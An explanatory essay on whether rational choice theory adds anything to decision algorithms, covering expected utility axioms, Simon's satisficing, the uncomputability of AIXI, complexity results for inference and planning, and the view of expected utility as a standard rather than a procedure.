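# Does rational choice theory add anything to decision algorithms? Expected utility and implementable learning rules

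## What does expected utility theory require, and what does it leave out?

Rational choice theory, which economics, philosophy and statistics share, is about how an agent should choose among its options. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists also use the theory to describe or predict what people do, but the dispute is about the normative version. In that version, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

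The principle of maximizing expected utility identifies a best option but gives no steps for finding it. Critics conclude that deciding depends mainly on algorithms and rules for learning from experience, and that the theory adds little to them. Defenders answer that someone still has to determine what an algorithm is for and how to evaluate it, and that the theory sometimes provides the algorithm too.

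### The formula

To find the expected utility of an act A, an agent lists the outcomes A might have, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o. P(o given A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) measures how much the agent values o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means a dry but encumbered walk in any weather, with a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

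The utilities have to measure how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order, because the distances can change the answer. Suppose the utilities are 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

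### Where the utilities come from

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers out of preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in their sense, is any option that yields specified outcomes with specified probabilities. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives roughly as follows:

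- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, the ranking survives when the same chance of some third prize dilutes both.

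Independence has drawn much of the criticism. In economist Maurice Allais's problem, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from each option.

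Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank lotteries exactly as the agent does. For example, suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility is the probability of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that would make the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that probability is three in four, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a probability exists. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a machine-checked proof of the theorem, uses continuity to construct the utility function.

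This argument derives utilities from preferences. The holidaymaker forms preferences without consulting a utility for Bangkok, and the theorist then works out that utility from the preferences. Giacomo Bonanno remarks in his textbook *Game Theory* (2015) that it would make no sense to ask a person for their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The theorem also requires completeness, which means that the agent must have a settled attitude to every pair of lotteries. An agent who is still wondering which of two lotteries to prefer does not yet meet this condition.

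The theorem does give such an agent some help. Once the holidaymaker has assigned Bangkok a utility of 0.75, they can calculate that an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth 0.375, and a 40% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) is worth 0.4. If they accept the axioms, they must then prefer the second gamble, without having to consult their feelings about it. A few judgements can settle many others in this way, but the theorem offers no method for making those first few.

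It also does not show what goes on inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, several philosophers have objected that an agent may fit the description of an expected utility maximiser without having the corresponding beliefs and utilities. The same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some in which the agent does not maximise expected utility.

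In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices without stated odds. Under his axioms, an agent's preferences among acts determine both its subjective probabilities and its utilities. This requires an even larger input, including preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

### What a procedure would need

Logicians call a method effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, when carried out without error, produces the desired result in a finite number of steps (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Most people now call such a method an algorithm. The definition puts no limit on how long the steps may take.

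The arithmetic in the expected utility formula is mechanical, but the formula becomes a procedure only when the agent can supply its inputs and search the options. The example gave the walker two options, but a real walker could also wear a raincoat, wait an hour or check the forecast. The agent therefore needs a way to generate the list of options and foresee the outcomes of each. The example also supplied the probability of 0.6, whereas a mountaineer with years of weather statistics still has to judge whether they apply to this mountain today. The utilities have to come from comparisons like the one about Bangkok. Finally, the agent needs a way to search the options when there are too many to score one at a time, and for some kinds of decision problem no algorithm can do this, or none can do it quickly.

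Choices that unfold over time involve further distinctions. The sale of a house illustrates them, in an example from *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who later coined the term "bounded rationality". Suppose one buyer comes on each of three days and offers $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 with equal probability. A refused buyer never returns, and the house must be sold by the third day.

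A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might observe. For example, a seller's policy might be to hold out for 300 thousand on the first day, take 200 thousand or more on the second, and take anything on the third. A greedy rule chooses the action that looks best for the next step alone. A greedy seller accepts the first offer, because any money today is better than none, and receives 200 thousand on average.

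A long-horizon procedure values an action by its effects over many future steps. Here it can work backwards from the third day, when the offer is worth 200 on average. On the second day, the seller should therefore refuse 100 and can accept anything higher. Reaching the second day with the house unsold is then worth (200 + 200 + 300) / 3, or about 233, so on the first day the seller should accept only 300. A seller who follows this policy receives about 256 thousand on average, over a quarter more than the greedy seller.

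All of this assumes that the seller knows the odds. A seller who does not know them would naturally use a learning rule, which is a formula that changes an agent's behaviour or estimates after each observation. Simon's uninformed seller sets a high acceptance price, then raises or lowers it in response to the offers that arrive until one meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

Simon also solved the general version of the informed seller's problem. On any day, the best acceptance price equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and setting later acceptance prices optimally. Simon pointed out that using such a price is trivial, but working it out requires almost complete information about the distribution of offers in every later period.

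### Simon's complaint

The house sale was part of Simon's wider attack on "economic man", the perfectly informed calculator of economic theory. In the same paper, Simon argued that classical models of choice require an agent to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, to rank all the payoffs consistently, and to know either what will happen or how probable it is. He found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. In chess, for example, a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. When Simon looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of two test positions.

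Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) put the complaint in terms that are still used. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon illustrated the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Once the prices, foods and requirements are fixed, the substantively rational diet follows, whatever the agent's psychology. A student of procedural rationality would instead study the method of finding that diet and how much computing it takes. A standard algorithm finds the optimal diet, so both kinds of rationality lead to the same answer. They may lead to different answers in the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the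 shortest round trip through a list of towns. Checking every route would eventually find it, but twenty towns already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Simon concluded that, for problems like this, a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. He did not foresee that programs would find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. But those programs used far more efficient procedures than checking every route, so their success, if anything, supports his emphasis on procedure.

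Simon proposed satisficing as a replacement for maximising. A satisficer examines options one after another and stops at the first that reaches an aspiration level, a threshold for what counts as good enough. This requires only a yes-or-no judgement on each option, not probabilities or a complete ranking. The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search tends to end with a choice. Because the agent stops at the first acceptable option, the choice can depend on the order in which it examines them.

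It is not entirely clear how far this departs from expected utility, since a seller who maximises expected price also takes the first offer above a threshold. That seller calculates the threshold, whereas the other finds it by trial and error. Many economists have absorbed Simon's point by including the costs of search and thought in what the agent maximises. Simon had already considered this in 1955 and replied that agents generally do not know those costs. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that Simon did not abandon expected utility as the normative standard for rational choice in his early writings.

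### Objective, yardstick, algorithm

The theory could contribute to decision algorithms in three ways, and a critic may be right to deny one of them but wrong to deny another.

The theory might supply an objective for a decision procedure. Both house sellers want money, but one counts only today's receipts and the other counts the expected price over the whole sale. Somebody has to choose between those aims before an algorithm can pursue either. A critic can answer that the objective is often the easy part. By Simon's account, economists who spent time inside large American corporations after the Second World War found that managers needed ways to work out, for example, what a dollar spent on research or advertising brought in, and didn't need to be told to maximise profit.

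Expected utility theory might measure how well a procedure does, even when the procedure doesn't use expected utility. Psychologists have asked people to predict a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O. People tend to guess X about 70% of the time and are right in 58% of cases, but they would be right in 70% if they always guessed X. We can calculate this loss without prescribing how anyone should think, and defenders who call the theory a standard for judging choices have this sort of use in mind. Simon granted something close to this in 1955 when he said that to decide which of two procedures is more rational, one usually has to construct a broader criterion that covers both.

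Lastly, the theory might supply the algorithm. The backward calculation for the house is a small example. Simon helped develop a larger one, a rule for setting a factory's production level from one period to the next. The general method for such problems required far too much computation. Simon and three colleagues assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, in which case only the expected values of future quantities affect the best decision, and finding it takes little computation. The result was the optimum of a simplified model and a good decision in a real factory. Simon did not regard it as substantively optimal and was inclined to class it as satisficing. A defender of the theory could just as fairly say that the theory supplied the algorithm, since the rule came from solving a classical optimisation problem.

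## Can any algorithm maximise expected utility?

An algorithm can clearly maximise expected utility in some cases. Simon's informed house seller needed only a few lines of arithmetic, because there were few possibilities to consider and the seller knew the odds. For harder decisions, an algorithm that finds the best option may take far too long to run, or may not exist at all, in which case a faster computer would not help.

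### Computing a utility function from preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that anyone can compute it. This matters little with a finite number of outcomes, since a theorist can write down an explicit definition. But economists often work with infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, and with lotteries such as a normal distribution over those sums. The usual proof then shows that the agent is indifferent between a lottery and exactly one mixture of a better and a worse lottery, but it gives no method for calculating the odds in that mixture.

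Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives a condition that guarantees such a method. For each simple lottery, meaning one with finitely many prizes and rational probabilities, there must be an algorithm that lists every simple lottery the agent strictly prefers to it, and another that lists every one the agent likes strictly less. The lists can be endless and in any order, as long as each lottery that belongs on them eventually appears. Lopez-Wild calls such preferences "computable continuous". If they also satisfy the classical axioms, the agent has a computable utility function, and the proof shows how to compute it from the preferences.

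The holidaymaker's utility for Bangkok is 0.75, on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. To find this value, the algorithm checks the lists for gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Eventually Bangkok appears among the things that are better than a 74% chance of Cardiff and among the things that are worse than a 76% chance, so its utility must lie between 0.74 and 0.76. Waiting longer will narrow the range further. But Bangkok never appears on either list for the 75% gamble, because the holidaymaker is indifferent between the two, and the algorithm cannot distinguish an item that will never appear from one that is slow to appear. So although it can calculate the utility to any precision, it may never establish that two options are exactly equal.

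This removes one possible objection to the theory, that the utilities might be uncomputable even when the preferences are computable. Lopez-Wild leaves some questions open, including how quickly an algorithm could find the utilities and whether the result extends to Savage's theorem, which also derives probabilities from the preferences. A companion paper, *Computable Qualitative Probability*, addresses part of the second question by computing probabilities from an agent's judgements about which events are more likely.

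The theorem is most useful to an economist who can observe someone's choices and wants to predict more of them. It is much less useful to the person choosing, because their preferences must already be computable and the theorem only converts them into another computable object. The person still has to form the preferences and search the options.

### An agent that considers every computable world

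Beliefs cause more trouble. Savage's theory requires an agent to have probabilities but does not dictate what they should be. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI that starts with a probability for every environment a computer program could generate. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The simpler an environment, the more weight AIXI gives it, in the following sense. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates environment ν, the weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), so that each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximises

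Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less. As rewards arrive and observations accumulate, the agent rules out environments that do not fit them.

AIXI is among the most complete specifications of an expected utility maximiser, since it fixes the prior probabilities, the utilities and the policy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of machine intelligence that researchers have built on AIXI. The measure scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, and AIXI's score is the upper limit. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

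Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI. Suppose someone had such a program. They could then write an environment that runs it to predict AIXI's next action. This environment gives no reward while AIXI acts as predicted, and full reward forever once AIXI does anything else. AIXI always follows its program, so it receives no reward, and over time its expected reward from following the program falls almost to zero. But AIXI gave this environment some weight from the start, so deviating from the program has an expected value at least as large as that weight. Once following the program has a lower expected value than this, it is no longer optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the program always finds the optimal action.

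An algorithm can still approximate some uncomputable functions. A function is limit computable if an algorithm can keep producing provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter suggest that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. They find that AIXI, as originally defined, does not meet it, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and although it doesn't matter which of them AIXI takes, it may be impossible to find out that they are tied. Second, the original definition for an endless future counted only rewards in histories that go on forever. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations, and it is hard to work out which.

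Leike and Hutter remedy both problems by letting the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and by counting all the rewards it receives, including those before an environment stops. The resulting agent is limit computable. This makes it a respectable mathematical ideal but not an effective procedure in the logician's sense, because the agent never learns when its provisional answer has become good enough to act on.

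Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that already knows which computable environment it is in. If a computer can calculate the discount on later rewards, an algorithm can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The discount makes rewards after some date too small to matter, so the algorithm can ignore them and search what is left in a finite, though possibly extremely long, time. This suggests that the main barrier to computing AIXI is its huge prior rather than maximisation itself. An algorithm exists for an agent with a modest list of hypotheses and a limited future.

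### When expected utilities do not exist

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount keeps their total below a fixed limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) shows that without such a limit, the expected utility of every policy can be infinite or undefined. The result holds if the agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given number. The agent must also give every computable environment some probability, and these probabilities must not shrink faster than a computer could keep track of.

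Expected utility can grow without end if the utilities rise as fast as the probabilities fall. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 2, the next has 1/4 and 4, the next has 1/8 and 8, and so on. Each adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Giving high-utility hypotheses much less weight does not solve the problem if a computer can bound how fast the probabilities fall. Some short programs print numbers so large that they outgrow every computable function as the programs get longer. For each of these programs, there is an environment that runs it and then delivers at least that much utility. Infinitely often, the utility is large enough to outweigh the environment's low probability and add at least 1 to the sum. These environments deliver their utility whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same problem.

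More computing power would not help, because there is no finite value to compute. De Blanc suggests several solutions. The simplest is to bound utility, which guarantees that the sums converge. An agent could also consider fewer environments, have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or base its utility on something other than its own perceptions. In the last case the theorem no longer applies, though the expected utilities might still not exist.

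*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider range of goals by giving the agent a utility function over entire histories of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Because there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, continuity also keeps utility bounded, so de Blanc's problem does not arise.

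Without continuity, there may be no best policy for an algorithm to find. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent receives a single reward the first time it takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes the action on step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever earns nothing, so every policy is worse than some other policy.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that if an algorithm can approximate the utility function from below, and the agent assumes the worst about environments that stop producing observations, then an algorithm can approximate the value of the optimal policy from below too. This value is somewhat better behaved than the corresponding value on other interpretations, and the agent can have a wider choice of goals. But they note that the result does not directly improve on the earlier approximations to AIXI, so the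 agent is no easier to run.

### Problems that take too long

These difficulties don't arise in most practical decisions. If there are finitely many options and outcomes and the probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the expected utility of every option and pick the best, but this can take too long.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or the cube, of the size of its description. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that meet this standard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives Sudoku as an example, since a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least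 as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try possible solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are PSPACE-complete. A typical one is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length, where each good move depends on what the opponent might do next.

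Most computer scientists expect that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it. According to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), the question was still unsettled in late November 2026, and even a proof that P equals NP might not yield an algorithm fast enough to use. NP-hard problems also do not necessarily take exponential time. In October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard problem about logical formulas needs exponential time. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for a formula with n variables. That grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm does not make the problem tractable.

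### Working out the probabilities

An agent often has to calculate the probabilities in the expected utility formula from other probabilities. A doctor may know how likely each disease is to cause each symptom, but want to know how likely a disease is in a patient with four symptoms. A Bayesian network records this knowledge in a diagram of variables, with a small table for each variable showing how it depends on those that directly influence it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use both results as part of a wider argument against Savage's theory.

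Calculating a probability can be as hard as finding out whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Suppose forty variables are each true with a probability of one half, and another variable is true exactly when the forty satisfy some complicated formula. The probability of the added variable is above zero if and only if some combination of the forty satisfies the formula. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the truth would also show whether such a combination exists, since it would have to be positive if one does and zero if none does.

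Random sampling does not solve this problem. If only one combination in about a trillion satisfies the formula, a million samples will almost certainly miss it. The agent could safely report that the formula is very unlikely to hold, and often that would be enough. But if the agent then learns that the formula does hold and has to work out what this implies about one of the forty variables, the samples are no help, because none of them satisfies the formula.

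### How policies multiply

Planning adds another difficulty, because an early action can change both the later options and what the agent will know when it faces them. In a standard model, the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. If the agent can see the state, it can work backwards from the end, as the house seller did, and the calculation takes polynomial time. The seller had only nine decisions to make, one for each of three possible offers on each of three days.

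Things are much worse when the agent cannot see the state and has only clues to it, as with a doctor who sees symptoms. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed. Suppose the agent has two actions, receives one of two observations after each, and acts ten times. Before the first action there is one possible situation, in which the agent has seen nothing. Before the second there are two, before the third there are four, and before the tenth there are 512. The total is

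1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

A policy chooses one of two actions in each of these situations, so there are 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. The agent's earlier actions do not add to the count, because the policy and the observations already determine them. Letting the agent act an eleventh time would square this number and then double it.

A planner can avoid checking every policy by working backwards through the possible sequences of actions and observations, choosing the better action at each point. Before the final action there are 4^9 such sequences, and over the ten steps there are 349,525 points at which to choose, which a computer can handle easily. Working backwards removes most of the search, but the number of choice points still roughly quadruples with each added step. With thirty steps there would be about 4 × 10^17, which is already impractical for most purposes.

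Better methods can do more, but there is reason to think that none works well in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning with hidden states over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. For an unlimited future, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can always correctly determine whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Leike and Hutter point out that these results already apply to a much narrower class of environments than AIXI considers.

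The undecidability result is compatible with Leike and Hutter's finding that an agent in a known environment can compute a nearly optimal policy. Their agent discounts the future and accepts a small loss, so it can stop looking ahead at some point. An exact comparison, however, may depend on arbitrarily small differences or on events arbitrarily far away.

### When the evidence is hard to read

In the planning problem, the number of possibilities grows with the number of steps. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) showed that even a single decision with a handful of states and actions can be intractable. In earlier results by the economist Modibo Camara, the difficulty came from a very large set of options. Liu's agent has only a few options and knows the utilities and the prior probabilities. It also has a description of how a random input and the true state produce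 a signal. The description does not include the probability of each signal in each state, so the agent has to work out what the signal implies.

One of Liu's examples is a regulator who understands how a drug's safety, the design of the trial, the patients' outcomes and the laboratory's procedures combine to produce a test result. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | Drug is safe | Drug is harmful |
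|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
| Reject | 4 | 5 |

Neither action is best in both states, so the regulator needs the test result to choose well. Liu proves that, in any problem like this, no polynomial-time algorithm picks the action with the highest expected utility for every possible test process and result. The proof assumes that P differs from the larger class PP, which would be true if P differs from NP.

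To prove it, Liu takes a logical formula and asks whether more than half of all combinations of values for its variables satisfy it. This problem is among the hardest in PP. The regulator should switch actions when the probability that the drug is safe crosses a certain threshold. Liu constructs a test with two possible results. After one of them, that probability falls just on one side of the threshold if more than half of the combinations satisfy the formula, and on the other side if they do not. A regulator who always chose correctly would therefore also solve the problem about the formula.

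Liu finds that accepting a slightly worse decision helps less than one would hope. The regulator in the table could ignore the test and always reject the drug. Rejecting yields 4 out of a possible 10 if the drug is safe and the best possible result if it is harmful, so always rejecting guarantees 40% of the highest available expected utility after any test result. No other fixed action guarantees more. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't use randomness can guarantee even 41% after every result of every possible test.

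Choosing at random raises the guarantee somewhat, if the regulator counts the average over the random choices. A fair coin toss between approving and rejecting averages 7 out of 10 if the drug is safe and 3 out of 5 if it is harmful, so it guarantees 60%. The best mixture, which approves with probability 3/7, guarantees about 66%. Liu argues that no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee more than this mixture does, under an assumption closely related to P differing from NP. So, with or without randomness, the regulator can guarantee in reasonable time only what it could guarantee without reading the evidence.

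Perhaps the regulator only needs to do well on average. Suppose half of all drugs are safe. Always approving then averages 5.5, while a regulator who could see which drugs were safe would average 7.5. The ratio is about 73%, and Liu shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the optimum for every test process. This result needs a stronger assumption, which many computer scientists also accept because the security of several encryption systems depends on it.

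An important exception is when a test has relatively few possible results. The regulator can then simulate the test many times for safe drugs and many times for harmful ones, count how often each result occurs, and choose as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. The number of simulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible results. This method can achieve any fraction of the optimal average below 100%, with any level of confidence short of certainty. Even with few possible results, however, the regulator can't meet the stricter guarantee, because that requires doing well after every result, and so never misreading even a rare one.

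### People and backpacks

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that such results undermine Savage's axioms both as a description of how people choose and as an ideal for how they should. A complete ranking of the available acts becomes unmanageable because the number of acts grows quickly. Ten goods make 1,024 possible baskets, and an American supermarket typically stocks over 40,000 items. Choosing the best basket within a budget resembles the NP-hard knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

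Economists often answer that people need not perform the calculation, so long as they choose as if they had. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence. Someone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has solved it by some means, and calling the solution "as if" does not make it easier to reach. This is a good objection to the claim that people fit the theory in every situation, but they could still fit it in the situations they usually face, if those are easy.

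The human evidence comes from an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts in which people solved knapsack problems with ten to twelve items. They could try out sets of items on a screen that showed the total value and weight. They had up to five minutes for each problem and were paid according to how close they came to the best solution. The experimenters measured a problem's difficulty by the size of the initial group an algorithm needed to solve it. The algorithm tries every group of k items and fills the remaining space with a greedy rule, adding the items with the highest value per unit of weight. The greedy rule alone solves an easy problem, while a hard one may need an initial group of four items.

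About 77% of participants solved the problems with k = 0, but only about 7% solved those with k = 4. They spent more effort on the harder problems and still did worse. They rarely used the full five minutes, so the time limit does not seem to be why they stopped.

The experiment is good evidence that computational difficulty affects human choices even when people know all the values and weights and face no risk. It is weaker evidence about what machines can do, because twelve items have only 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check in a moment. NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and these problems were small, although simple shortcuts failed on them as they do on larger ones.

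Bossaerts and colleagues also object to treating this kind of ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who does not know which items belong in the backpack could assign each a probability and update it by packing random selections. One of their examples has 82 ways of filling the backpack until nothing more fits. Listing them all takes 82 steps, whereas drawing them at random would take about 245 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the best one. People in the experiment did much better than random sampling. They seemed to start with the greedy rule and then, in many cases, search more systematically. Bayesian updating on random samples is a poor method here, but expected utility theory does not require an agent to collect information that way.

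### Are real problems as hard as the worst ones?

Most of these results concern the worst case. They show that, under the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm solves every problem of a certain kind, but nearly all the problems people encounter may still be solvable quickly. The travelling-salesman problem, for instance, is NP-hard, yet programs have solved very large examples of it. Liu says explicitly that the theorems do not show that every test or signal is hard to interpret.

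Bossaerts and colleagues also discuss this reply. For several of the hardest problems in NP, including knapsack, researchers have found that the most demanding examples tend to fall within a narrow range of some measurable feature. Other NP-hard problems become tractable when a particular feature stays small. However, little is known about where everyday decisions fall, and many of the real examples researchers have studied turned out to be highly complex. The reply is therefore plausible for some decisions but untested for most.

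In some settings, hard problems are also the normal ones. Encryption works only if typical messages are hard to decode, so anyone whose best action depends on the content of an encrypted message faces a hard problem almost every time. Liu suggests that a company or other sender might similarly try to make its disclosures difficult to interpret. An agent facing such opponents gains little from the average problem being easy.

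Some problems that are hard to solve exactly are easy to approximate. In one of the knapsack problems that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, with ten items and a weight limit of 265, the best selection has a value of 375. A greedy rule that packs the items in order of value per unit of weight, and stops when the next one does not fit, reaches 322, about 86% of the optimum, with almost no computation. The algorithm that the experimenters used to measure difficulty always achieves at least 80% of the optimum when it starts from groups of up to four items, and larger groups raise this guarantee towards 100%. Bossaerts and colleagues are right that many problems are hard to approximate, but the knapsack problem is not one of them. A participant who missed the best selection may well have lost very little value.

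The results on inference and signals are a better argument against relying on approximation, because even a rough approximation can be infeasible to guarantee in those problems. These are again worst-case results, and whether a problem can be solved quickly in practice usually depends on whether it has some special structure. A test may have only a few possible results, the state of the world may be visible, or costs may follow a convenient curve, as in Simon's factory. Fast algorithms exploit these features, and an algorithm designed for one kind of structure may be useless for another.

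The expected utility formula is the same in all these cases, so a designer cannot learn from it which structure to look for, which supports the critics. But once a designer has found the structure, the formula can define the problem that the fast algorithm solves, as it did for the factory and for Liu's simulated tests. Some defenders also apply the theory to choosing a program for a limited machine, an approach called bounded optimality. Bossaerts and colleagues warn that approaches like this can bring back the original difficulty, because working out the best use of limited computing power may itself be intractable.

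## Is expected utility a standard for judging choices and not a method of making them?

The problems with computing expected utility would be very damaging if the theory required people to calculate before they act, but many defenders reply that this was never its purpose. "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure," the philosopher James Joyce wrote in 1999, in a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes. For Joyce, the theory describes what makes a choice right. An agent doesn't have to assign probabilities, calculate anything or have the concept of utility. The agent's beliefs and desires, wherever they came from, only need to fit together so that an observer who knew the agent's preferences could represent the agent as maximising expected utility.

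Philosophers had already used this defence in ethics. Act-utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and critics objected that it is hard to apply in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. For example, a nurse in a crowded emergency ward may save the most lives by following a checklist and never thinking about overall consequences. An act-utilitarian can recommend the checklist for that reason.

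Some philosophers think probabilities and utilities are real features of an agent's mind, a view Lopez-Wild contrasts with Joyce's. If the agent can also discover them by introspection, expected utility theory does prescribe a calculation. The intractability results are clearly a problem for that view, but it is less obvious whether they are a problem for Joyce's.

### Mazes and sums

In the 2018 essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares ideals of this kind to the triangle inequality, the theorem that going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. The theorem holds in any ordinary maze, however people navigate it, and even if they don't know which path is which.

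A walker in a maze can't just take the shortest path, because nothing at a junction shows which branch is on it. Someone with a poor memory might instead keep their left hand on the wall, which always works if the walls connect the entrance to the exit. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully tells this walker that the shortest path goes right. Yudkowsky argues that the walker may still be wiser to go left, because switching walls even once could leave them circling a detached block of walls forever. The best turn for someone using the left-hand rule can therefore differ from the turn on the shortest path. Still, the most that a better method could save is the difference in length between the walker's route and the shortest path. That possible saving might inspire the walker to write a phone app that maps the maze.

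Yudkowsky calls this law-thinking. He contrasts it with toolbox-thinking, which treats every method as a tool that suits only some jobs. Someone who thinks this way tends to hear "this rule is optimal" as an instruction to use the rule everywhere. Yudkowsky replies that a law limits what any tool can achieve. No heat engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised design nobody can build, and the limit applies even to engineers who have never heard of it. Similarly, he argues, an agent who breaks the rules of probability and expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning roughly that some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. He takes this to be true even of agents that lack the computing power to do better.

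The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality makes a similar comparison with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine the sum of any two natural numbers, but nobody uses them to teach children to add. A good arithmetic course for children differs from a good one for adults, although both teach the same sums. Even a psychologist who only describes how children do arithmetic relies on the axioms, at least to distinguish a child who is trying to add 2 and 3 from one who is writing the digits side by side. By analogy, expected utility would be the standard for decisions, advice would depend on who is deciding, and psychology would describe what people do.

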